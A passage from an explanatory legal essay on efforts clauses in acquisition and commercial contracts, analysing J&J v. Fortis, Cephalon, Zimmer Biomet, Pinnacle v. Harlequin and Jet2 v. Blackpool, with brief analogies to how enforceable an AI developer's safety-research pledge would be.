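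These dates determined when each payment lapsed, but J&J's duty to work towards the payments came from a separate efforts clause. J&J promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to achieve each regulatory milestone, and the contract defined the phrase. J&J's effort and spending had to match its usual practice for "priority medical device products" of similar commercial potential at a similar stage. Both sides understood that J&J had only one such product, an orthopaedic robot called Velys. In setting its level of effort, J&J could take ten factors into account:

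1. the product's efficacy and safety
2. the risks of developing and selling it
3. competing products from other companies
4. patents and other proprietary rights
5. the likelihood and difficulty of regulatory approval
6. the product's regulatory status and the scope of any approval
7. legal proceedings over the product
8. any clinical hold, recall or withdrawal from the market
9. advice from regulatory experts, and guidance or developments from the FDA
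10. expected and actual profitability and return on investment

Another clause limited how J&J could use the last factor. It barred J&J from acting with the intention of avoiding an earnout payment and from basing a decision on the payment's cost.

### How iPlatform lost ground

The deal closed on 1 April 2019. Within days J&J began Project Manhattan, an internal contest between iPlatform and Verb. Auris's managers had expected a supportive "technology audit". They learned that J&J had capped its budget for robotics research, and concluded that J&J would keep only one of the two robots. Over 25 days, eight surgeons tried seven demanding operations on both machines, including a gastric bypass much harder than anything Auris had planned for its first clearance. More than 80 Auris employees dropped their scheduled work to get an early prototype ready, and their hurried fixes set the programme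 back.

iPlatform completed all seven operations, and J&J decided that it was the better machine. Vice Chancellor Lori Will, who tried the case in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for business disputes, nevertheless held that the contest alone broke J&J's promise. A priority device, she wrote, "would not have to endure a costly battle merely to remain operative".

J&J then merged the two projects. It moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team they had just been competing against. Within a year, every engineer in iPlatform's original clinical engineering group had left. Verb's programmers insisted on rewriting the software, and many of Auris's programmers left too. The contract let J&J reach the milestones with a combined robot, so the merger was not a breach in itself. But in September 2019 J&J had forecast a one-year delay. Before approving the plan, the chief executive,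 Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, and the chief financial officer replied that the figure improved "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment".

On appeal, J&J argued that its engineers had not combined the hardware until late 2021, too late to have caused the first missed milestone. LeGrow did not need to resolve this, because Will had found that J&J breached the contract when it endorsed the plan in late 2019, and J&J did not dispute that date. On this reasoning, a company can break an efforts promise by adopting a plan it knows will set back the goal, even before anyone carries the plan out.

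J&J also made the first target harder. Auris had considered seeking its first clearance for gastric bypass, decided this was out of reach for 2021, and negotiated an easier milestone. After the sale, J&J insisted on the bypass because it wanted a full-featured robot that could compete with da Vinci and help sell J&J's instruments. One executive complained that Auris's team was too focused on quick clearance "as opposed to a great product with commercial viability". But J&J had started Velys with a simple version, and Will held that J&J's obligations to the sellers barred it from putting short-term profit or a more distinctive product ahead of the milestones.

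The last breach concerned staff bonuses. In August 2019 the FDA told the companies that first-generation robots like iPlatform could no longer use the 510(k) route. J&J's regulatory staff expected no significant delay from the change, but in April 2020 J&J wrote the value of all the milestones down to zero, citing the FDA's decision, and booked a gain of about $983.6 million. Two months later it replaced the bonuses Auris's staff could earn for reaching the milestones. The new plan offered one bonus, for a general-surgery clearance by the end of 2023, two years after the first milestone expired. Executives told the staff that the original milestones had been "canceled". By the end of 2021 J&J had shelved iPlatform without submitting it to the FDA for approval.

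Fortis Advisors, which represented Auris's former shareholders, sued in October 2020, more than a year before iPlatform's first deadline. If J&J had promised only results, Fortis would have had to wait for the deadline, unless J&J had clearly refused to perform. Because J&J also owed continuing effort, Fortis could sue over what J&J was already doing.

### Discretion within the priority standard

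On appeal, J&J did not contest most of these facts but argued that the ten factors allowed all four decisions. It said that Project Manhattan tested safety and development risk, that the merger and the harder target served competitiveness and profit, and that the new bonuses responded to developments at the FDA. Its lawyers wrote that no sound business would pursue a milestone regardless of the commercial case against it, since "a merger agreement is not a suicide pact". Falstaff had made much the same argument about Ballantine.

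LeGrow rejected the argument because of the order of the clause's terms. The clause first required efforts to achieve each milestone, then set the level of those efforts by J&J's practice for priority devices, and only then listed the factors. The factors therefore let J&J adjust its efforts within the priority standard. If any one of them could override that standard, J&J could treat iPlatform in ways it had never treated Velys and still claim to have kept its promise, and the word "priority" would have no effect. The profitability factor would also have let J&J consider the cost of the earnout, which the contract required it to ignore.

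The factors did protect J&J in its work on Monarch. One $100 million milestone required clearance for Monarch to destroy diseased tissue using a J&J catheter. A patient in a study of the catheter had died, and the FDA had opened an investigation. Fortis argued that J&J should promptly have started a new clinical study. J&J instead tried to persuade the FDA that no further trial was necessary. It failed and missed the deadline at the end of 2022. Will called these efforts flawed but commercially reasonable, since J&J would have saved time if the FDA had agreed.

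LeGrow used the comparison to explain the limits of J&J's discretion. J&J could choose among reasonable paths towards a milestone, but it could not take steps that "predictably undermined" the iPlatform milestones to serve other business aims. The law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, quotes the full sentence containing that phrase as the court's answer on the ten factors. Both robots were late under the same contract and owner, but J&J had misjudged the fastest route for Monarch, whereas it had knowingly slowed iPlatform for other reasons.

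J&J's spending didn't excuse it either. J&J told the court that it had put $2.25 billion into the programme, but Will found that much of the money had gone to Verb and other projects. LeGrow agreed that the question is how a company uses its resources towards the promised goal, whatever the size of its budget. A company can therefore underfund a project while spending heavily on the department around it. By analogy, an AI developer that had promised research on controlling future systems could not answer a complaint merely by citing its total safety budget if most of that money paid for filtering the output of current products.

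### The company's own practice as a comparator

Lawyers call the J&J clause inward-facing because it measures a buyer's effort against the buyer's own conduct. An outward-facing clause measures it against the conduct of similar companies. LeGrow observes in a footnote that inward-facing clauses usually favour buyers, since a company that normally makes modest efforts promises nothing more. But such a clause can be demanding when an industry leader promises the treatment it gives its priority products. J&J had told Auris during the negotiations that its own standards were higher than the industry's.

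The choice also affects what evidence a seller needs. In *Bloor* the judges relied partly on rival brewers whose circumstances were only roughly similar. Will needed only one well-documented comparator from inside the same company, J&J's Velys project. J&J gave the Velys team aggressive timelines and cash incentives for quick clearances. It did not make Velys compete for survival, merge it with a struggling project or abandon its regulatory strategy.

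The comparison was easier because J&J itself had identified Velys as the comparable device. If a company has no other project of similar importance, or keeps its priorities vague, a court applying an inward-facing clause may have little to compare the company's efforts with.

### A clearance route the contract had not named

The $400 million milestone required a 510(k) clearance, which iPlatform could no longer get for its first use after the FDA changed its policy. Both sides had assumed the 510(k) route would be open, and the contract did not say what would happen if it closed. Will held that the implied covenant of good faith obliged J&J to seek De Novo approval instead, and that this approval would satisfy the milestone. J&J's staff had forecast a delay of only 60 days, and Auris had built five spare months into the schedule.

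LeGrow reversed this part of the judgment. She described two main uses of the implied covenant. It can stop a party from abusing a discretion the contract gives it, for which she cited Cardozo's opinion in *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*, and it can fill a gap when something happens that the parties could not have anticipated. J&J's contract had no such gap, because all eight regulatory milestones named 510(k) clearance and the list of factors mentioned "developments from the FDA". The change was also foreseeable. In October 2018 the FDA had told Auris that it was unclear whether the 510(k) route was appropriate for iPlatform, and a month later it announced plans to modernise the route. Fortis stressed that 510(k) had been the only logical choice at signing, and the FDA had reassured Auris before the deal. LeGrow answered that this showed the risk was small, not that it was unforeseeable.

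LeGrow's closest precedent was *Cincinnati SMSA v. Cincinnati Bell* (1998). A partner had promised not to compete in "Cellular Service", which the contract defined by the licences then in existence. The regulator later created a new class of wireless licence, and the court refused to extend the promise to it. LeGrow thought Auris's shareholders had an even weaker claim, because De Novo review already existed when they signed.

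The result is harsh because Will found that the different route would have made almost no difference to time or cost. A few words in the contract about alternative routes would have protected the shareholders. Will had valued the milestone at 75% of $400 million, based on the two sides' combined pre-merger estimate of its chances, so the reversal removed $300 million. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein's *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* also attributes $300 million of the original award to that milestone.

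J&J hoped to escape liability for the other iPlatform milestones as it had for the first. Those milestones also required 510(k) clearance, but that route would have reopened once iPlatform had De Novo approval for an initial use, because the approved version could then serve as the predecessor for later ones. LeGrow therefore held that J&J's express promise obliged it to seek De Novo approval where the later milestones depended on it. J&J objected that De Novo applications succeed about half the time, against 84–86% for 510(k) applications. LeGrow replied that general statistics did not disprove Will's findings about this robot. That left an award of $600 million for the five remaining milestones, or 80% of their combined value. According to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis, the Court of Chancery entered an agreed final judgment of about $811 million on 26 January.

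So the court required a step the contract never mentioned because it led to a goal the contract named, but the court would not replace that goal. Anyone who wants to add a duty to a promise later has to show that the promise's words already require it, or that it addresses an event nobody could have anticipated. It isn't enough that the duty would be reasonable, cheap or consistent with the deal's purpose. LeGrow also cites a 2009 earnout case in which a seller, Squid Soap, argued that the buyer had to spend at least $1 million on marketing. The contract set no minimum, and the court refused to imply one that the seller could easily have asked for.

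The same reasoning would limit what a critic could read into OpenAI's promise, in its charter, to do the research required to make AGI safe. It might be sensible to add a fixed share of the research budget or a duty to publish every safety result, but anyone could have foreseen in 2018 that people would want such terms, and OpenAI did not include them. The critic would do better to argue that a particular piece of research is "required" for safety, because the charter uses that word.

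### Why Cephalon could stop

Ception's main asset was an antibody called reslizumab, which limits the growth of eosinophils, white blood cells that cause inflammation when the body makes too many. The company hoped to use it to treat a form of asthma and a disorder of the gullet called eosinophilic oesophagitis. According to *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (Glasscock, 2024), Cephalon paid $100 million in 2009 for an option to buy Ception, then followed the trials. The oesophagitis trial, on 228 children and adolescents, missed one of its two main goals because patients on a placebo also reported feeling better. The asthma trial went well. In 2010 Cephalon bought Ception for $250 million and agreed to pay up to $200 million more if American and European regulators approved the drug for asthma, and up to another $200 million if they approved it for oesophagitis.

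The contract gave Cephalon "complete discretion" over the drug and said the company had no obligation to run clinical trials. That discretion was subject to its promise to use commercially reasonable efforts to reach the milestones, which had no deadline.

Cephalon worked on the oesophagitis programme for about a year and a half, with help from two former Ception scientists. It first asked the FDA to accept lower eosinophil counts, together with patients' return to foods they once had to avoid, as evidence that the drug worked. It then proposed turning a continuing safety study into a test of effectiveness. When the FDA rejected both ideas, Cephalon designed a study that would randomly take some patients off the drug and compare them with those who stayed on it. The FDA rejected that too. It wanted proof from a validated questionnaire that patients' symptoms had improved, and Cephalon had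 no such proof. After spending more than $7.5 million, Cephalon told the FDA in November 2011 that it was stopping.

Teva, a larger drug company, had bought Cephalon the month before and taken on its promise. Teva spent an estimated $1 billion on the asthma version, won approval in 2016 and paid Ception's former shareholders the full $200 million for that use. The drug sold poorly because patients had to receive it by infusion at a medical facility and its label warned of a potentially fatal allergic reaction. Teva did not restart work on oesophagitis.

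The shareholders' representatives sued in 2018, complaining that Teva had spent nothing on oesophagitis for six years and had not seriously reviewed the prospects. They also had an email in which a Teva programme leader wrote that oesophagitis was now scientifically viable, but that the $200 million milestone payment might be "the 'killer'". Teva hired consultants to assess the programme only in December 2016, two months after one of the representatives had complained in writing. In April 2017 the consultants reported that success was unlikely.

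Glasscock ruled for the companies after a five-day trial. He found that Cephalon had made a real attempt and had stopped for good reasons. Teva could reasonably put its money into the asthma version, which had better trial results, and later decide that a drug with the same infusions and the same warning would not sell for oesophagitis either. The FDA had said it was eager to keep working with Cephalon, but Glasscock dismissed this as "anodyne encouragement". He conceded that Cephalon could have done more, but the contract did not require it to do everything possible.

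### A comparator with the buyer's own problems

The contract defined commercially reasonable efforts as what a company with substantially the same resources and expertise as Cephalon would do, given the work and cost involved. When Glasscock refused to dismiss the case in 2018, he suggested that the court might compare Cephalon with real companies. At trial, the sellers compared it with some of the world's largest drug makers, including Amgen and AstraZeneca. Another of their examples, Sanofi-Regeneron, had kept developing a different drug for oesophagitis after mixed early results. The defendants replied that these companies had revenues of about $14 billion to $48 billion, compared with Cephalon's $2.2 billion, and that their oesophagitis drugs worked differently from reslizumab.

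After hearing the evidence, Glasscock abandoned the comparison with real companies because no other company faced the buyer's conditions. He asked instead what a reasonable company in the buyer's position would have done. He mentioned two companies that had dropped oesophagitis drugs after similar trial failures, but only to support a conclusion he had reached on other grounds.

Under Glasscock's test, the buyer had to go ahead unless a reasonable company with the same limits and risks would have stopped in its own interest. He adapted the test from *ev3 v. Lesh* (2014), a medical device dispute in which the buyer owed only good faith. He let the buyer count every cost, including the opportunities it would give up and the milestone payments.

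The milestone payments can change the outcome of this test. Suppose a drug is certain to win approval and will earn $150 million after development costs. A company that owes nothing on approval would develop it. A buyer that owes the former shareholders $200 million on approval would lose $50 million, so it could reasonably stop. The larger the payment the sellers negotiated, the more easily the buyer can justify abandoning the drug. J&J's contract prohibited this calculation, so its finance chief's remark about the contingent payment counted against J&J, while Teva's "killer" email did little to help the sellers.

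The sellers objected that Glasscock's reading protected them only against a buyer that harmed its own interests. He accepted that the protection was limited but said they had agreed to it in return for $250 million in cash and a chance of more. The objection still has force, because a buyer rarely needs a contract to make it pursue its own profit. A buyer that neglected a promising drug through poor management would fail the test. Falstaff would have fared much better under it, because it made more money by letting Ballantine decline.

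Glasscock also required the sellers to show that Teva's six years of inaction were unreasonable, whereas Friendly had shifted the burden of proof to Falstaff once Bloor had shown indifference. Glasscock noted that the contract had no date after which Teva could sell the drug for oesophagitis without paying. When a contract has such a date, the buyer may gain by delaying the launch until it has passed. Teva had no such reason to delay, so the sellers lacked one possible sign of bad motive. Without a deadline, they also had no date on which inaction plainly became failure.

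In *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (2025), a brief order of 24 January, the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment for the reasons in Glasscock's 2018 and 2024 opinions. The same five justices heard J&J's appeal later that year. The contracts and the facts most easily explain the different results, since both courts enforced the efforts clauses the parties had written.

Judging a buyer's efforts against those of similar companies doesn't always favour the buyer. When the drug company Alexion bought Syntimmune, it promised the efforts typical of biopharmaceutical companies of similar size and scope. Goodwin Procter's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million for Breach* reports that the Court of Chancery found Alexion in breach in September 2024 for its treatment of Syntimmune's main drug, and set the damages in June 2025.

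### What a complaint must allege

On 1 May 2026, in *Meyers v. Zimmer Biomet Holdings, Inc*, David (2026) made clear that a seller has to identify a measure of effort well before trial. Zimmer Biomet had bought Embody, which made implants for repairing tendons, for $155 million plus up to $120 million in earnouts, of which it paid about $72.6 million. Zimmer Biomet promised commercially reasonable efforts, but the contract did not define them and gave the buyer "sole discretion" over running the business.

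The sellers complained that Zimmer had employed too few sales representatives, cut the research budget and delayed clinical studies. David accepted, for the purposes of the ruling, that the efforts promise limited Zimmer's discretion. She still dismissed the claim, because the sellers had not explained why these decisions were unreasonable by the standards of Embody, Zimmer or the industry. They had mostly listed ways Zimmer departed from Embody's old plans, which the contract did not require it to follow. Some of the delayed studies would always have finished after the earnout period, so their timing could not have affected the payments.

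At the hearing, the sellers' lawyer argued that the company had repeatedly chosen the slowest of several reasonable options to avoid paying. David held that choosing among commercially reasonable options could not breach the efforts clause. She also dismissed the implied covenant claim because the contract already set a standard for the buyer's conduct, leaving no gap for the covenant to fill.

One part of the sellers' fraud claim survived, their allegation that a Zimmer executive had told them the company already had budget approval to hire 94 sales representatives. The alleged statement was about a present fact, so it could have been false when he made it. The sellers could not sue over his prediction that Zimmer would hire the representatives, because the final contract replaced earlier promises. Will had drawn a similar line in the J&J case. She found fraud in Gorsky's assurance that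 the Monarch tissue milestone was highly certain, and LeGrow upheld that finding. Gorsky had given the assurance ten days after J&J's deal team learned of the patient's death and the FDA's inspection. But Will treated J&J's general praise of its own skills and resources as sales talk.

A critic of an undated safety pledge would likewise have to compare the developer's research with something, such as how the developer staffs its most important commercial models or the safety work of similar companies, and explain why the difference was unreasonable. Saying that the research was slower than the public had hoped would not be enough. OpenAI's charter names no comparator, so the critic would also have to justify the choice of one.

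### Facts that separated breach from permitted failure

| | iPlatform: breach | Monarch tissue milestone: no breach | Reslizumab for oesophagitis: no breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of effort | J&J's usual practice for priority devices | The same | A reasonable company in the buyer's position |
| Could the buyer count the cost of the earnout? | No | No | Yes |
| Technical prospects | Working prototype that J&J judged better than Verb | New use depended on a catheter under FDA investigation | Main trial had missed one of its two goals |
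| Main cause of delay or failure | J&J's contest, merger and harder first target | The FDA insisted on further trials | The FDA rejected three plans, and Cephalon lacked proof that symptoms improved |
| What the buyer expected from its decision | A later launch and missed milestones | A faster clearance, if the FDA agreed | Savings on a drug unlikely to win approval or sell well |
| Treatment of comparable projects | Velys kept its simple first target and its staff incentives | Monarch also kept a simple first target and faced no internal contest | Two other companies dropped oesophagitis drugs after failed trials |
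| Incentives | New bonuses ignored most of the milestones | J&J was still trying to reach the milestone | No final date that the buyer could wait out |

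## Pinnacle v. Harlequin and Jet2 v. Blackpool Airport: when an efforts promise is too vague to enforce

The J&J and Cephalon contracts both defined the effort they required. Many efforts promises don't, and a court then has to decide whether they are definite enough to enforce. Two courts reached opposite results on promises that called for "best" efforts without specifying what anyone had to do. In 1981 a federal judge in New York refused to enforce one in a dispute over a series of paperback thrillers. In 2012 the English Court of Appeal enforced one against an airport, although one of the three judges dissented.

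### A promise to try to agree

Pinnacle Books had published Don Pendleton's action novels, *The Executioner*, since 1969 and had sold about 20 million copies. Its 1976 contract with Pendleton covered books 29 to 38 and gave Pinnacle an option to renew "on terms to be agreed". If the two sides could not agree "after extending their best efforts", Pendleton could offer later books to other publishers, but none could come out until three months after book 38.

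According to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Pinnacle Books, Inc. v. Harlequin Enterprises Ltd* (1981), Pinnacle's editorial director, Andrew Ettinger, began discussing a renewal with Pendleton in 1978, but a dispute over foreign royalties held up the deal. In November 1979 Ettinger moved to Harlequin, a Canadian romance publisher that wanted to try action stories, and by January he was meeting Pendleton on Harlequin's behalf. By then Pinnacle had resolved the royalty dispute and thought a renewal was close. In February 1980 Pendleton told Pinnacle that he was going to see Harlequin in Toronto and wanted to pause their talks. He signed a preliminary agreement with Harlequin and, in May, a full contract for twelve *Executioner* books a year plus spin-offs.

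Pinnacle sued Harlequin for inducing Pendleton to break his contract. Pinnacle could win only if the renewal clause was binding. Harlequin argued that the clause was an agreement to agree, which courts do not enforce, and that it was too vague. Judge Kevin Duffy rejected the first argument because the clause required the parties only to work towards an agreement actively and in good faith, not to reach one. He accepted the second, writing that a court can enforce a best-efforts promise only if there is "a clear set of guidelines" for measuring the effort.

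Duffy accepted that the guidelines could come from the circumstances rather than the contract itself if the parties were working towards a specific goal. In *Bloor*, for example, the judges could look at Falstaff's abilities and at how it had sold similar beer. His other example was *Perma v. Singer*, a dispute over a patented device that was not yet fit to sell. In a passage reproduced on Trans-Lex, a legal database at the University of Cologne, the court read best efforts to mean that Singer had to keep working with Perma for a reasonable time to solve the device's problems. Singer could stop if making the device fail-safe would take far more effort and money than the engineering and economics justified.

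Duffy thought a promise to negotiate was different. Nobody in a negotiation has to make or accept a particular offer, and Pinnacle's clause left every term of the new contract open. He therefore saw no way to decide whether Pinnacle had made its best offer, or whether more than a year of talks amounted to Pendleton's best efforts. In a footnote, he suggested that a ban on negotiating with anyone else for a fixed period, or a right to match any rival offer, would have given him a standard. Two years earlier, in *Thompson v. Liquichimica*, his own court had enforced a promise to negotiate with best efforts. Duffy disagreed with that decision, but added that the planned deal there was apparently more specific.

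Duffy's reasoning is convincing on price but less so on Pendleton's decision to stop negotiating. A judge can tell whether someone kept negotiating without knowing what a fair royalty would be, and Pendleton paused talks with Pinnacle to hear from a competitor. Duffy could have treated the pause as a possible breach without judging the terms of the deal. Pinnacle would still have struggled to prove any loss, because nobody could know whether Pendleton would have signed.

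### Where New York judges look for criteria

Later judges have not cleared up the uncertainty in New York law that Friendly complained about in *Bloor*. *Commercial division update* (Hall and Archer, 2023) shows that the state's mid-level appeal courts generally demand objective criteria but disagree about where a judge may find them. In *Cross Properties v. Brook Realty* (1980), on which Duffy relied, one of these courts accepted that circumstances outside the contract could supply the criteria. Another refused to enforce the clauses in *StoreRunner v. CBS* (2004) and *Brown v. Business Leadership Group* (2008) because the contracts contained no objective criteria. The same court had said in 2000 that a duty of best efforts is "implicit in every agreement", so its rulings together imply a duty that is unenforceable in many contracts.

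Judges in the Commercial Division, New York's trial court for business disputes, have been more willing to look outside the contract. In *Maestro v. Pradera* (2012), Justice Bransten pointed out that in *Van Valkenburgh*, the publishing case that both *Bloor* judges used, New York's highest court had enforced a best-efforts clause that had no written criteria. In *Glanzer v. Air Line Pilots Association* (2013), a pilots' union had promised to use its best efforts to find someone else to pay its investment banker's fee. Justice Friedman compared the union's conduct with how it had obtained such payments under earlier contracts, and sent the case to trial.

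In a third dispute, *Chocolate Factory* (2014), a developer had promised its best efforts to obtain tax benefits for a block of flats. The contract required it to file all the applications, and official regulations and a guidebook explained how. The developer filed an incomplete application on time, then ignored several notices that it was incomplete. Justice Demarest found a breach, but Hall and Archer warn that a claimant who wins on this approach at trial could still lose on appeal.

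The strict view is probably a minority one in the United States as a whole. Thau quotes a treatise on company acquisitions by Lou Kling and Eileen Nugent, who think that "probably the overwhelming majority" of decisions have upheld best-efforts clauses without objective criteria. He also cites rulings that relied largely on the goal of the promise. A federal appeals court applying Texas law required only "some kind of goal or guideline", and a Maryland case enforced a promise to use best efforts to maximise a company's profits. English judges have based most of their law on the same idea.

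### An airport that wanted to close at nine

Blackpool Airport, a small regional airport in north-west England, had been losing money for years when it signed a 15-year agreement with the low-cost airline Jet2 in September 2005. The agreement was a short letter written with little legal help. Both sides promised to "use their best endeavours to promote Jet2.com's low cost services". The airport also promised to use all reasonable endeavours to give Jet2 a cost base that would help it keep its fares low. The letter covered passenger charges, marketing payments and car parking passes, but not opening hours.

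The airport normally opened from 7 am to 9 pm. For more than four years it also handled Jet2 flights outside those hours. In 2008 a subsidiary of the construction group Balfour Beatty bought control of the airport and began trying to cut its losses. Ryanair, the airport's biggest customer, left the next year, and Jet2 declined to base a third aircraft there. In July 2010 the airport's company secretary told its public relations advisers that the contract prevented it from getting rid of Jet2, "but we could make it really difficult for them to operate". That October the airport gave Jet2 seven days' notice that it would refuse flights scheduled outside normal hours. Jet2 had to divert two flights to Manchester.

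Judge Mackie, sitting in the High Court, found the airport in breach in *Jet2.Com Ltd v Blackpool Airport Ltd* (2011). He read "promote" to mean "advance", because the letter dealt with advertising separately. Low-cost airlines fly each aircraft on two or three return trips a day, which means early departures and late arrivals. In presentations to Jet2 before the deal, the airport had recognised the need for flexibility, and two other airlines were already flying there outside normal hours. Mackie thought the need to operate outside those hours was too obvious for the parties to have written down.

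The airport argued that it did not have to act against its own commercial interests, since opening for a single flight cost much more than the flight brought in. Mackie accepted that a company trying to get something from a third party, such as planning permission, does not have to sacrifice its interests. But Blackpool controlled its own opening hours, and it had taken on the risk of losses when it signed. He wrote that the efforts wording would be "in effect the ultimate exclusion clause" if the airport could stop whenever the contract became unprofitable.

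Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal decision on best endeavours clause* (2012) reports that the airport lost its appeal. Lord Justice Moore-Bick, with whom Lord Justice Longmore agreed, held that the airport had to do all it reasonably could to help Jet2's business succeed and grow. Like Friendly, he left room for a limit on losses, since he saw force in the argument that the airport could stop if it became clear that Jet2 would never make money at Blackpool. He also approved Mackie's refusal to declare the hours the airport must keep for the rest of the contract, because nobody could predict the next ten years.

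### An uncertain goal and an uncertain amount of effort

Moore-Bick distinguished a clause too uncertain to bind anyone from a binding clause whose exact limits are hard to state in advance. He considered the promise to promote Jet2's services binding in this second sense. The judges did not have to list everything else it required to decide that refusing evening flights broke it. He was much less sure about the promise to provide a cost base, which he called "too opaque" to interpret with any confidence, but he did not have to rule on it.

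Longmore turned the distinction into a test, which Norton Rose Fulbright quotes in *High Court rules that "reasonable endeavours" did not save an agreement* (2025). Courts should usually enforce a best-endeavours promise unless its object is "too vague or elusive", or the parties have provided no criteria for judging the effort. For Jet2, he found a criterion in the airport's conduct. He said that once the parties have begun performing a contract, the one who wants to change the status quo should have to justify doing so. By analogy, a developer that closed a safety research programme after running it for years would have to explain why, even if its original pledge set no minimum.

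Lord Justice Lewison dissented. He thought a court must consider both the object of the promise and everything the promisor might do to reach it, including in situations unrelated to the dispute. A promise to promote an airline's business could cover almost anything, so he saw no way to define its limits. The agreement did not mention opening hours, and he concluded that it did not regulate them. In his view, Mackie had made a contract for the parties. Lewison also objected that Longmore came close to using the parties' later behaviour to interpret their agreement, which English law does not allow. But Macfarlanes' *Using your best endeavours* notes that he was reluctant to find the promise unenforceable.

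Lewison was right that the majority left the airport without a clear rule. The airport learned that it could not close at nine in 2010, but not whether it could in 2015 if its losses grew. His alternative would have been worse for Jet2, which would have lost the whole promise because nobody could define its limits. The parties had signed for 15 years and could hardly have foreseen every decision that might help or harm the airline, so a broad promise with disputed limits was probably the best protection Jet2 could get.

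English judges usually reach the same result as Duffy did in *Pinnacle*, even though a renewed publishing contract seems a clear enough object to pass the English test, since anyone can see whether the parties have signed one. In *Little v Courage* (1995), which Mackie quoted, Lord Justice Millett said that a court can enforce a promise of best endeavours to obtain planning permission or an export licence, but not one to reach an agreement. Someone who wants planning permission can draw up plans, file forms and answer objections, and a judge can compare that work with what a diligent applicant would do. But a negotiator gets closer to a deal mainly by making concessions, which the law leaves each side free to refuse.

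The same difficulty arose in *Salem v Salem* (2024), a family dispute over a West African trading business. The relatives had promised reasonable endeavours to agree on a process by which an expert would value and divide the business. The High Court held that even if this object was certain, the judge had no objective way to assess how reasonably the relatives had negotiated. *Pinnacle* fits Longmore's second exception for the same reason. But Duffy also considered it important that every term of the renewal was open. If the parties had already settled the royalty and the number of books, he could have judged more easily whether one of them was being obstructive. He therefore lacked a measure of effort partly because the object was vague, which supports Lewison's view that a court can't fully separate the two.

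Judges have differed over how far the rule against enforcing promises to negotiate extends. In *Dany Lions v Bristol Cars* (2014), according to Clifford Chance's *Contentious Commentary* (2014), Mrs Justice Andrews extended it to promises to seek an agreement with a third party, because a court will rarely have a standard for judging the effort. Counsel's *Problems of uncertainty endeavours clauses* describes *Astor v Atalaya* (2017), a case about a mine in which Mr Justice Leggatt disagreed with part of her reasoning. The buyers had promised to use all reasonable endeavours to obtain a loan and restart mining by the end of 2010. Leggatt held that the promise was certain enough to enforce and continued after the target date, but that the buyers had not broken it. In *Brooke Homes v Portfolio* (2021), a developer won £13.4 million after talks over a new town in Oxfordshire broke down. CMS's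 *"All reasonable endeavours" considered by the High Court* reports that the judge expected the other side to make an active effort, even if this somewhat harmed its commercial interests.

On these tests, OpenAI's charter promise to do the research required to make AGI safe resembles *Perma* more than *Pinnacle*, because OpenAI can do research without anyone else's consent. It is less clear whether "safe" is a definite enough object. The *Jet2* judges could interpret "promote" because both sides knew how low-cost airlines work, whereas researchers disagree about what would make AGI safe. Following Moore-Bick, a judge would not need a complete definition of "safe" to find that a company doing no safety research was breaking the promise. If the company did some research but critics thought it was the wrong kind, the judge would have much less basis for finding a breach. A promise by rival developers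 to try to agree on common safety limits would be even harder to enforce, since each could reject any limit the others proposed.

### Do "best" and "reasonable" mean different things?

Many lawyers believe that the adjective before "efforts" determines how hard a promisor must try. Thau reports that an American Bar Association (ABA) committee ranks five efforts standards, and he proposes his own definitions for three of them.

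| Standard | ABA committee | Thau's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Best efforts | Essentially everything in the party's power | All reasonable steps within the party's power |
| Reasonable best efforts | Somewhat less, though possibly still substantial | None |
| Reasonable efforts | Nothing beyond what is typical in the circumstances | One or more reasonable steps |
| Commercially reasonable efforts | Nothing commercially harmful | Reasonable efforts, plus anything more that the industry expects |
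| Good faith efforts | Honesty and fair dealing | None |

Most American courts that have considered the question reject such rankings. In a 2012 case about fuel cells, a federal judge in New York observed that the state's courts use "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts" interchangeably. In *Holland Loader v. FLSmidth* (2018), another New York federal judge read commercially reasonable efforts as requiring some conscious exertion, but not so much that it endangers the promisor's business. Thau notes that New York judges describe best efforts in much the same way. The merger agreement in *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017) used both "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts", and the Delaware Supreme Court held that each phrase required all reasonable steps to complete the deal.

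A few judges disagree. A New York federal judge wrote in 1996 that reasonable efforts were "indisputably less stringent" than best efforts, and a California appeals court took a similar view in 2002. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, dissented in *Williams* and called commercially reasonable efforts a comparatively strong commitment, though weaker than best efforts.

Thau gives several reasons why lawyers keep bargaining over words that most courts treat alike. Few contracts end up in court, and at large firms the lawyers who draft them often work in a different department from those who litigate. Even if the wording would not sway a judge, a company that has agreed to "best" efforts may take the job more seriously. Thau also suggests that a lawyer who knows the case law could concede the phrase in return for a better price.

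Kenneth Adams, a leading writer on contract drafting, opposes ranking efforts phrases by how much they demand, and his reasoning favours a single standard of reasonable efforts. He argues that if best efforts means more than reasonable efforts, the promisor has to act unreasonably. He also thinks that courts could not predictably apply a long scale of slightly different phrases, just as they cannot predictably separate ordinary, gross and reckless negligence.

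Thau answers the first point with the distinction in *Rhodia v. Huntsman* between taking one reasonable course and taking all of them. Even the stricter duty, to take all of them, would not require anyone to do anything unreasonable. Thau also argues that if a contract uses two phrases, the parties probably meant two different things, and a court that treats the phrases as equivalent ignores what the parties agreed. He expects clearer standards to encourage settlements and spare juries instructions like those in *Macksey v. Egan* (1994), where a Massachusetts judge explained best efforts in terms of reasonableness, good faith, the promisor's capabilities and its own interests together.

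He cites England and Canada as evidence that a ranking can work. The leading Canadian case, *Atmospheric Diving Systems v. International Hard Suits* (1994), holds that best efforts is a higher duty than reasonable effort and means "leaving no stone unturned", within the purpose of the contract. To avoid damages, a promisor that has fallen short must prove that it would have failed anyway. Friendly had placed a similar burden on Falstaff.

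The English evidence is weaker than Thau suggests. In his own textbook, which Littleton Chambers quotes in *Best Endeavours and Reasonable Endeavours*, Lewison calls it only "probable" that best endeavours is the more onerous duty. *Jet2* did not settle the matter, because both sides accepted that "best" and "all reasonable" endeavours meant the same thing in their contract. Thau also gives no figures showing that English or Canadian companies litigate less over these clauses. Supporters of a ranking disagree about the order. The ABA committee puts commercially reasonable efforts below reasonable efforts, while Thau defines them as at least as demanding.

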